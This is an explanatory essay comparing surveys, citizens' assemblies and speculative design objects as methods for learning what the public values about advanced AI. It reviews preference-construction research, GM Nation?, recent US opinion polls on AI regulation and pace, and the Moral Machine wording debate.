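# How to learn what the public values about advanced AI: speculative objects, surveys and deliberation compared

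## Values, publics and the three families of methods

Governments, AI companies and researchers want to know what the public values about advanced AI. The term covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the AI agents that use these models to carry out tasks for a user, and possible later systems with abilities beyond any human's. There are three families of methods for learning what people value. In a survey, a researcher asks a large sample of people the same fixed questions, one person at a time. In organised deliberation, a smaller group reads about a subject, questions experts and talks it over before giving its view. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose members the organisers choose by lot and who write recommendations after several days. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey people before and after the discussion.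 A speculative object is a film, product or setting from an imagined future, which a designer makes to provoke reactions rather than to sell. All three are forms of elicitation, which means getting people to state or show what matters to them.

Suppose a researcher uses each method to learn how much the same woman thinks an AI agent should be allowed to do without first asking its user. The questionnaire offers her five boxes, from "nothing" to "anything it judges useful". She has perhaps twenty seconds to answer, nobody to consult and nowhere to write "it depends". She ticks "small tasks that cost no money".

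As a member of a citizens' assembly, she spends several days on the question with strangers. An engineer explains how agents fail, and a consumer lawyer explains who pays when they do. She has to give reasons that people unlike her could accept, because the group is writing a rule for everybody. She votes to let an agent do anything its user can undo within a day.

The speculative object is a letter, dated a few years ahead, listing what her agent did while she slept. The agent moved a dental appointment, switched her to a cheaper electricity supplier and sent her sister an apology in her name. Nobody asks her a question. She laughs at the first two items but is furious about the apology, even though it cost nothing, she could have taken it back the next morning, and it would have been allowed under both her survey answer and her assembly's rule. The researcher then has to work out why she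 was angry.

She gave all three responses sincerely. Whether one of them is closer to what she values depends on what a value is, and on whether she held one on this subject before anyone approached her.

### Value, attitude and preference

According to the chapter *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract motivational goals that hold across situations. Privacy and human control are values in this sense. An attitude is a tendency to judge one particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. A preference is a ranking of options, and economists usually require it to be complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). The woman in the example may value running her own life, have a hostile attitude to software that writes to her family, and prefer an agent that checks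 with her only about messages to one that checks with her about everything.

The distinction matters because, as John P. Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), people's opinions of a new technology can shift quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those opinions stay fairly steady. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and physical safety and over 80% supported privacy. Such broad agreement settles very little because, as Nelson also points out, everyone is for fairness but people disagree vehemently about what is fair in a given case. Most of the difficulty in studying public values about AI lies in getting from a general value to a judgment about a particular case.

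### Non-attitudes

A survey researcher can get an answer to almost any question, even from people who have no view on it. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues they changed sides so often that they seemed to respond almost at random. He called such answers non-attitudes in a 1970 essay.

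He also had a way to estimate how common they were. His model divided the public into people with a real and unchanging opinion and people who guessed at every interview. For example, 100 people might answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, 20 with a real opinion and 80 guessing at random. Between the first two interviews, about 40 of the guessers will switch sides and 40 will repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched is therefore a guesser, and their second answers should not predict their third. Of the 60 who gave the same answer twice, one third have a real opinion, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be about one third. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the actual answers followed this pattern closely.

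Unstable answers alone do not show that someone has no opinion. Someone with a settled attitude will also give unstable answers to a vague question, and someone who feels the pull of two considerations, such as convenience and control, may answer from whichever comes to mind first. Both have views, but a single closed question is a poor way to learn them.

People are more likely to have non-attitudes on some subjects than on others. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint*, an article on public opinion about nuclear power, distinguishes easy issues from hard ones. On easy issues, people constantly meet others who offer them a shortcut from their values to a position. Hard issues are technical, and fewer people offer such shortcuts. How politicians and other elites frame an issue also matters, as does how much attention a person pays to it. AI as a whole has become a loud public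 controversy, but which actions an AI agent should clear with its user is probably still a hard issue for most people.

### Articulated values and basic values

Much research on attitudes assumes that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, even if they have never put them into words or numbers, and that careful questioning can bring those opinions out. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), by the decision psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, calls this assumption "an article of faith". Such opinions are called articulated values. If people have them, a questionnaire can record them without shaping them, and the researcher's only duty is to keep it free of bias.

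*Knowing What You Want* concludes that when people do not know what they want, "the method becomes the message". A procedure can confuse respondents, which adds random error, or hint at the correct answer, which pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. It can also make opinion look more extreme and more coherent than it is.

The rival assumption is that people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values because, as Fischhoff (2006) put it in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. They look for cues as they do so, and the sources of those cues may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. On this account, the woman in the example had a firm wish to run her own life but no stored opinion about apologies sent by software, so she had to derive one. The five boxes and the letter gave her different cues.

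A researcher who assumes that people have articulated values will read too much into answers that respondents made up on the spot, while one who assumes that people have only basic values may read too little into views they have held for years. Which risk is greater depends on the question. For example, a person who has lost money to a faulty agent may well have an articulated view about spending limits but none about whether agents should be able to refuse to be switched off.

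### Constructed preferences

Some of the best evidence that people build preferences while answering comes from studies of gambling. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed more than two decades of this research. In one experiment, at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The risky bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the risky one.

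Rational choice theory rules this out. It requires procedure invariance, which means that the order of a person's preferences must not depend on how a researcher elicits them, just as the heavier of two stones is the same on a pan balance and on a sliding scale. Slovic explains the reversal by suggesting that people give more weight to the feature of a bet that matches the question. A price is a sum of money, so people who set one start from the largest sum they could win and adjust downwards too little, while people who choose between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

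The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals but reproduced it, even after controlling for weak incentives, bargaining habits and the possibility that participants behaved differently because the experimenters were psychologists. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Researchers cannot create those conditions for questions about AI systems that do not exist yet.

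Reversals also occur in decisions about public policy. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4% of cases. People who choose look for a reason they can easily defend, such as "it saves more lives", whereas people who fill in a number have to work out a trade-off.

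These results are consistent with people having stable values but no stable preferences among policies. Respondents in the road-safety study presumably cared about lives and money under both procedures, but the rate at which they traded one for the other changed. *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) lists factors that affect such preferences, including time pressure, framing and the complexity of the task. A twenty-second questionnaire, a four-day assembly and a letter from the future differ in all three.

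### How procedures make the publics they consult

Sociologists also worry about who the "public" is. In *Consulting citizens*, Lezaun and Soneryd (2007) use "technologies of elicitation" for instruments, such as discussion groups and citizens' juries, that organisers design to generate lay opinions and feed them into policy. They argue that organisers help to produce the public they consult by deciding who may speak and what counts as speaking properly.

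Their main case is GM Nation?, a debate on genetically modified crops in the UK between 2002 and 2004. Anyone could attend the six large meetings, the 40 or so regional ones or the more than 600 local ones, and people sent in 36,557 feedback forms. The organisers feared that campaigners would swamp the "ordinary" public, so their consultants also recruited ten closed groups of seven or eight people. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members kept diaries in between. The recruiters turned away anyone who had already taken part in group discussions of the subject, or who had worked for a campaigning organisation or the biotechnology industry in the previous five years. They accepted only those farmers who said they had a completely open mind.

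According to the official report, GM crops hardly figure in ordinary people's lives, so those who attended or wrote in unprompted must be unusual. By that reasoning, even a very large turnout could not have counted as evidence of public concern. In its reply, the government called the closed groups an important "control" on the open meetings and contrasted their uncertainty with the crowds' hostility. But most participants in the closed groups had become more worried and more negative about GM crops as they learned more.

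Lezaun and Soneryd studied only this debate and a small Swedish forum on mobile-phone radiation, and for the British case they relied on published documents. They argue that, before anyone in the closed groups spoke, the organisers had already decided that people without opinions were the real public. This argument does not depend on bad faith, and they accuse no one of it. Marres and Lezaun extend the argument from meetings to objects, devices and settings, so it also covers speculative objects. Visitors who react to a letter from the future in a gallery are a kind of public that the designer and the gallery helped to assemble.

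Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no collective will exists independently of the procedures for finding it, only more or less reasonable representations of it. An ordinary poll represents people's instinctive opinions on fixed options, and a deliberative poll represents their reflective opinions on fixed options. They add that a reasonable representation is not arbitrary, because it responds to real changes in what people want. Procedures can therefore be compared even if each has a different public.

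### Three tests for comparing the methods

None of these papers gives a common standard for judging surveys, deliberation and speculative objects, so the three tests below are working definitions made for this comparison.

A method *reveals* a value if the result survives irrelevant changes of procedure and fits what people later judge or do. Irrelevant changes include reordering the answer boxes or asking people to price two options instead of ranking them. New information about how agents fail is relevant, so a change of mind after hearing it does not count against the method. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany where participants' informal judgements conflicted with the results of a formal procedure. At least one of those results fails the test, but we cannot tell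 which from the conflict alone. Passing the test does not prove that a method reveals a value, because a bias shared by every version of a questionnaire can also produce stable results. Conduct can mislead too, since people who click "accept" on every permission request may still care about control.

A method *misses* a value if the same population voices it under another method. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) found that tasks using images and stories drew out a broader range of environmental values than direct questions did. The population has to be the same to isolate the effect of the method. The open and closed strands of GM Nation? differed in their participants as well as their activities, so nobody can say how much of the gap between them came from the method. The richer method may also have introduced the value, which is why this test needs the next one.

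A method *shapes* a value if people who went through it differ afterwards from a control group of comparable people who answered the same questions without going through it. A before-and-after comparison is not enough. The closed GM groups grew more negative over two weeks, but so might anyone who followed the news during a national debate or knew that a second interview was coming. These groups were also not a control in this sense, although the government called them one, because they had been through more of the procedure than most people at the open meetings.

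If people already have articulated values, a researcher who shapes their opinions while measuring them has spoiled the measurement. If they have only basic values and must work out the rest, some shaping is unavoidable and the sensible course is to do it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) drew this conclusion in *Valuing Environmental Resources* about surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. They argued that survey designers should work as architects building a defensible expression of value, not as archaeologists uncovering one. Advocates of deliberative polls reason in a similar way. They want to know what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the matter, and a poll that changed nobody's opinion would tell them little more than an ordinary survey.

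Researchers who help people construct their preferences can also shape those preferences to suit themselves. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw this danger in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference and has to avoid dominating it. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes the harsher charge that citizens' assemblies are technocratic population management. A control group can show that an assembly changed its members' views, but not whether they moved towards their own basic values or the organisers'. To learn that, a researcher would have to know what the members cared about when they arrived, then check whether they can justify their new views in those terms and whether they still hold them some months after the assembly.

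## What representative surveys ask and find

Of the three kinds of methods, only surveys can estimate how many people in a country hold a view. A pollster questions one or two thousand people and treats their answers as representative of the population. How reliable the estimate is depends mainly on how the pollster found those people.

### How a sample comes to stand for a country

In a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and nobody can join by volunteering. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the panel used for a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, draws home addresses from a US Postal Service file covering 90% to 98% of the population. It posts a letter and an advance payment to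 each address and invites the adult with the next birthday to join.

About 12% of the people who were sent a letter answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those whom Pew then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members sampled for this survey completed it. Multiplying the four figures gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't on the question being asked. Pollsters try to remove such differences by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. If people without a degree are 60% of adults but 40% of respondents, each of their answers counts one and a half times. Pew weights by age, gender, education, race, religion, party, past vote, volunteering and frequency of internet use, among other things. Internet use matters because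 people who rarely go online are hard to reach with a web survey and may well see AI differently. Pew also interviewed 126 people by telephone. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a general distrust of researchers.

An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. The pollster selects from them to match the population and then weights the answers. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens in this way from 31 March to 2 April. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, drew 1,202 adults from several such panels and had a response rate of 7.9%. That rate isn't directly comparable to Pew's 3%, because it covers only people who had already volunteered for a panel. Nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being on one, so the results depend more on the weighting.

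The margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. For a percentage near 50 in a random sample of *n* people, it is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, so 1,099 people give ±3.0 percentage points. Unequal weights widen it. YouGov's weights ran from 0.05 to 5.0, so one person's answer could count about a hundred times as much as another's. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of weights that average one. YouGov's *s* was 0.809, which brings the margin to the ±3.8 it publishes. Its 1,099 respondents therefore give about the same precision as an unweighted random sample of 660 people.

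Some pollsters don't adjust the margin of error for weighting. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group on AI risk, reports ±2.2 points for a weighted sample of 2,000, which is the margin before any such adjustment. With an opt-in panel, even the adjusted margin is valid only if weighted volunteers answer as a random sample would.

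### Equal voices and comparisons over time

The best argument for surveys is that they give everyone an equal say. In GM Nation?, nobody could tell whom the people sending in feedback forms represented. A probability panel is about as likely to include someone who would never attend a public meeting as it is to include a campaigner. Because everyone answers the same questions, pollsters can also compare answers across groups and years.

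Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
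| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The national figure has hardly changed since then, even though models have become far more capable.

The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, according to Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among older people, the increase came mostly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The same survey found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Other pollsters got similar results: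 about seven in ten in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 64% in YouGov's survey.

In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries in a comparison summarised in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). US figures are therefore a poor guide to how the public in general feels about AI.

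Surveying the same people again can reveal more than drawing a new sample each time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares two waves of interviews with adults from a probability panel. The first wave interviewed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and the second interviewed 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part in both. Opinion of AI as a whole changed little. The share expecting its impact on the US over ten years to be negative went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. But opposition to "the construction of new data centers in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. It grew among Democrats (57% to 69%) and even more among Republicans (39% to 54%).

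Each wave had a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so a change of less than about five points between waves could plausibly be due to chance. Only the answers on data centres changed by more than that. Comparing the two full samples puts the increase in opposition to data centres between 6.9 and 16.6 points. Using changes in the answers of people who took part in both waves narrows the range to between 9.0 and 16.1 points.

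The second interview also allows a check for non-attitudes. People's two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match between their relative positions in the two waves. The correlation for how often they had used AI in the past month was 0.66. Their opinions were about as steady as their reports of their own behaviour, which makes it unlikely that most people were guessing. However, the first correlation covers only 1,089 people, presumably because the rest had answered "not sure" at least once, and those people are the most likely to have no opinion. Distinguishing people who guess from people who change their minds also takes more than two interviews, and Converse needed three to do it.

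Another problem is that group comparisons seldom show what caused what. In the summer wave, 29% of people who used AI often expected it to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it in the past month, the figures were 9% and 54%. Using AI may make people more favourable towards it, or people who already favour it may be more likely to use it.

### Regulation, pace and superintelligence

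Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Annenberg found that 68% say the government has done too little, and YouGov found that 48% want AI "much more regulated" and another 27% "somewhat more". They agree much less about who should regulate it, and *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) reports this pattern across the polls. In Annenberg's spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while 33% were unsure. Yet only 31% told YouGov they would support the federal government blocking state laws on AI, and 30% had no view. Non-attitudes are most likely in answers like these, where the question is a technical one about jurisdiction and about a third of people are undecided.

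Opinion on the pace of AI is clearer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said it was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 64% from an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, after the heads of leading AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown. The three polls used different samples and their results were within eight points of each other, so the majority probably does not depend on any one pollster's methods. However, the questions were about AI in general, so they cannot show whether people would slow only the most advanced models.

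CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults that CBS ran with YouGov on 16 to 18 September. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to halt it altogether, and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

Those answers are in tension, and a question that forces a choice can show which consideration people put first. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between speed and avoiding mistakes, and 77% preferred that companies get AI right even if progress is slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the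 Brakes on AI* (2025).

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, paid YouGov for two earlier polls on the subject, both in 2023. In the first, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The second, in September, covered superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than humans. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent it. The institute chose the questions, and the polls are three years old.

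It is also unclear what people rejected. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 10% said that AI is already more intelligent than people, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to become so, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were unsure. Someone who thinks AI is already more intelligent would take a ban on superintelligence to cover an existing product, while many of those who think it unlikely would take it to cover something imaginary.

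### Few questions about values

Pew's question about concern and excitement measures a mood. Annenberg's question about regulation measures a policy choice. Neither measures a value.

Questions about values are rare. Annenberg's two waves contained 20 items on AI. Fourteen were forecasts of AI's effects, three were policy choices, one measured worry about losing work, and two covered how much people had heard about and used AI. YouGov published results for 30 questions. Thirteen were about forecasts and other beliefs, six about people's jobs and experience, five about policy, four about feelings and two about trust. YouGov did not publish results for another 55 questions, some of which may have been about values.

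When people forecast AI's effects, the value at stake is usually taken for granted. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, and 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. Privacy and cures are presumed to be good, and respondents did not have to say how much of one they would give up for the other.

A forecast is also easy to misread. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 5% of people in the spring wave expected AI to have a positive impact on "Relations between the United States and China", while 43% expected a negative one. The August edition lists the same figures under "U.S. competition with China". The two labels differ in meaning, since someone who thinks AI will worsen relations between the two countries may still expect the US to win the competition.

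Worries look closer to values, but they mix how much people care about something with how likely they think it is. YouGov asked how concerned people were about possible results of AI, and 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos and recordings, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% about the erosion of privacy, 45% about the replacement of jobs and 18% about AI ending the human race. These figures don't rank what matters most to people, since hardly anyone would consider deepfakes worse than human extinction. Most people presumably think deepfakes are much more likely.

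YouGov also asked whom people trust more to decide on the use of deadly force. Military leaders got 53% and the military's AI systems 3%, with the rest saying both equally or not sure. Respondents may believe that a human should answer for every killing, or they may only doubt that the machines are accurate. A follow-up question about a system that makes fewer mistakes than officers do would help separate these explanations.

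The AP-NORC poll comes closer to measuring values, because respondents rated how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This ranking is only weak evidence of people's priorities, because respondents could rate every goal very important without giving anything up.

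The best evidence for a value is the same concern turning up in different situations. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that, across a series of medical and administrative tasks, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. They largely did not want it working without human oversight. Together with the AP-NORC result and the worries about oversight in YouGov's survey, this makes human control the value best supported by surveys. But the surveys leave open what counts as control, such as whether a doctor who reviews and approves 200 AI diagnoses an hour is exercising it.

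Respondents cannot raise topics the pollster left out. Neither Annenberg's items nor the ones YouGov published cover AI agents acting for their users, so the woman who was furious about the apology to her sister would have had nowhere to say so. Some pollsters, including Slingshot Strategies in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, now collect spoken answers instead.

### Different pictures of AI

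"AI" means different things to different people, especially in questions about the future, and even a perfect sample and a neutral question don't solve this problem. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than the professionals and 28% thought it would be in a decade. The figures were 34% and 37% for creating software, and 10% and 13% for complex ethical decisions. The difference was larger for diagnosing illness, at 22% and 31%. Many respondents apparently imagine the AI of the 2030s as much like today's, while others in the same survey expect it to surpass human intelligence. Respondents who agree that AI's effects will be negative may therefore be worried about quite different systems.

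In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to describe AI to a friend. They recruited participants through Prolific, an opt-in platform for research studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The descriptions fell into four groups: 132 people described AI as a system that finds patterns and makes predictions, 81 as a human-like companion, 76 as a force that disrupts jobs and society, and 41 as an assistant that saves time.

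The researchers mainly wanted to compare the public with the people who shape AI. Participants rated their hope and fear on scales from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they hoped for and feared. They then read the views of at least five of the 100 figures on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI. Finally, each participant saw ten random pairs of goals and chose the one in each pair that they wished society had spent money on. The goals were drawn from 20 hopes and 20 fears that the figures on the list had expressed.

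Moreira and colleagues used the ranking produced by the votes to score how far the priorities of different groups on the list were from the public's. For each group, they averaged the positions of its hopes and fears in the public's ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, weighting each by how often the group had mentioned it. A score of 0 would mean complete agreement, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. The figures under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older figures were furthest away. The priorities of women and people of colour on the list poorly matched those of women and people of colour in the public.

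Lost jobs were the most common fear in both groups, with 144 mentions by the public and 13 by the prominent *Time* figures. The next most common were irresponsible use and misinformation among the public, and loss of privacy and irresponsible use among the prominent figures. Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears losing control of AI whereas the prominent figures stress regulation, but their counts do not show such a clean contrast.

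The two groups also answered different questions. The researchers took the prominent figures' hopes and fears from *Time* interviews about each person's achievements, then rewrote them in a uniform style. In such an interview, a founder will mostly talk about her company. As in GM Nation?, both the people and the procedure differed, so either may explain the gap between the lists.

Another weakness of the public's ranking is that participants could rank only the fears and hopes voiced by people on *Time*'s list, the group the researchers were comparing them with. Participants' own written answers contained 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes, but the researchers put none of these to a vote unless someone on the list had voiced it too.

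## How wording, answer options and their authors change survey results

If pollsters leave out the answer most people would give, they can report a preference that hardly anyone holds. The best-documented example concerns self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website, launched in 2016, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the car killed one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another group if it swerved. The software varied nine factors at once, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

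The researchers used conjoint analysis to estimate each factor's separate effect. They took the share of cases in which visitors spared characters with a given feature, subtracted the share for characters with the opposite feature, and averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age, the difference was 0.49, so visitors choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also strongly preferred to save people over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

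The Moral Machine website did not let visitors answer that cars should ignore a person's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They randomly assigned 2,352 people, in roughly representative US and UK samples, to one of two questionnaires. One asked, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other also let people answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally. When people had to choose between the sexes, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every comparison except the number of lives.

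Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They wrote that it would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering version on 843 people, in which the car decided whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

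The reply also reported new data from the Moral Machine. After 13 scenarios, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common setting for sex, fitness and status was equal treatment, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios. On age, they still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and visitors may have moved it too little, as people do when they price bets. It is therefore unresolved whether the public wants cars to favour children.

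A forced choice shows which way people lean if a feature has to count, but not whether they think it should count. It can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for sparing women when many other things varied. When nothing else distinguished the two groups, nearly nine in ten people gave the same answer, because even a slight preference was enough to decide it. The preference for saving more lives is better supported, because it held in every format.

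### Descriptions of AI and missing answers

According to *What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's overview of research, survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions. Some changes of wording matter little, though. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks", which critics often say misleads the public. In the study, 718 Americans gave their opinions before and after reading several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured little or no difference between human-like and plain wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing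 control and AI's overall effect on society, and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report these changes as Bayes factors, which give how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The safety testing result is less certain because they asked different questions about it before and after. Views on how far users and developers are to blame for harm, and on whether AI will replace workers, hardly changed.

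A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures alone, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. Another experiment, by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, found that people stayed aware of AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, as Huber reported for the University of Zurich.

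A text that frightens people may still do little to make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk the least. A pollster who counted people willing to join a campaign would therefore rank the public's concerns differently from one who measured how much each text lowered people's opinion of AI.

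Pollsters can't avoid wording effects by defining AI in neutral terms, because reading a definition can itself change people's answers. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants answered nine questions about their understanding of AI before and after reading a definition of it, and reading it changed their answers. But if pollsters don't define AI, respondents supply their own definitions. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Of those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

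Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. However, nobody assigned them to think about society, and people who already dislike AI may be more likely to mention society. A better test would randomly add "for you" or "for society" to the question. Second Raven took the statement from a 2025 Ipsos poll in which Americans split 42% to 41%, yet its respondents agreed by 50% to 20%. Wording can't explain this gap, so the two samples must have differed in some other way.

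Ipsos used an agree-or-disagree statement, which presents only one side, and people without a firm view tend to agree with such statements. Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement is more balanced because it names both feelings and varies which comes first. But its third answer, "equally concerned and excited", always comes last, and people who answer online have no "don't know" option. In June 2025, 38% chose "equally" and only 1% gave no answer (Pew Research Center, 2025). Some of that 38% probably had no view. The few people interviewed by phone could say "don't know", but Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) combines those answers with refusals.

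### Safety against innovation

In the Fox News and Axios Harris polls, about eight in ten people chose careful AI development over fast development. Each poll offered a single forced choice, so the results show little about how strong that preference is. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

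Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (about 56% of the time against 44%). The gaps on who should be in charge and at what level were only about three points. The 12-point gap is far smaller than the roughly 60-point gap in the polls. Part of the difference arises because respondents could not choose on safety when both proposals in a pair aimed at it. The rest may be because they had other things to weigh.

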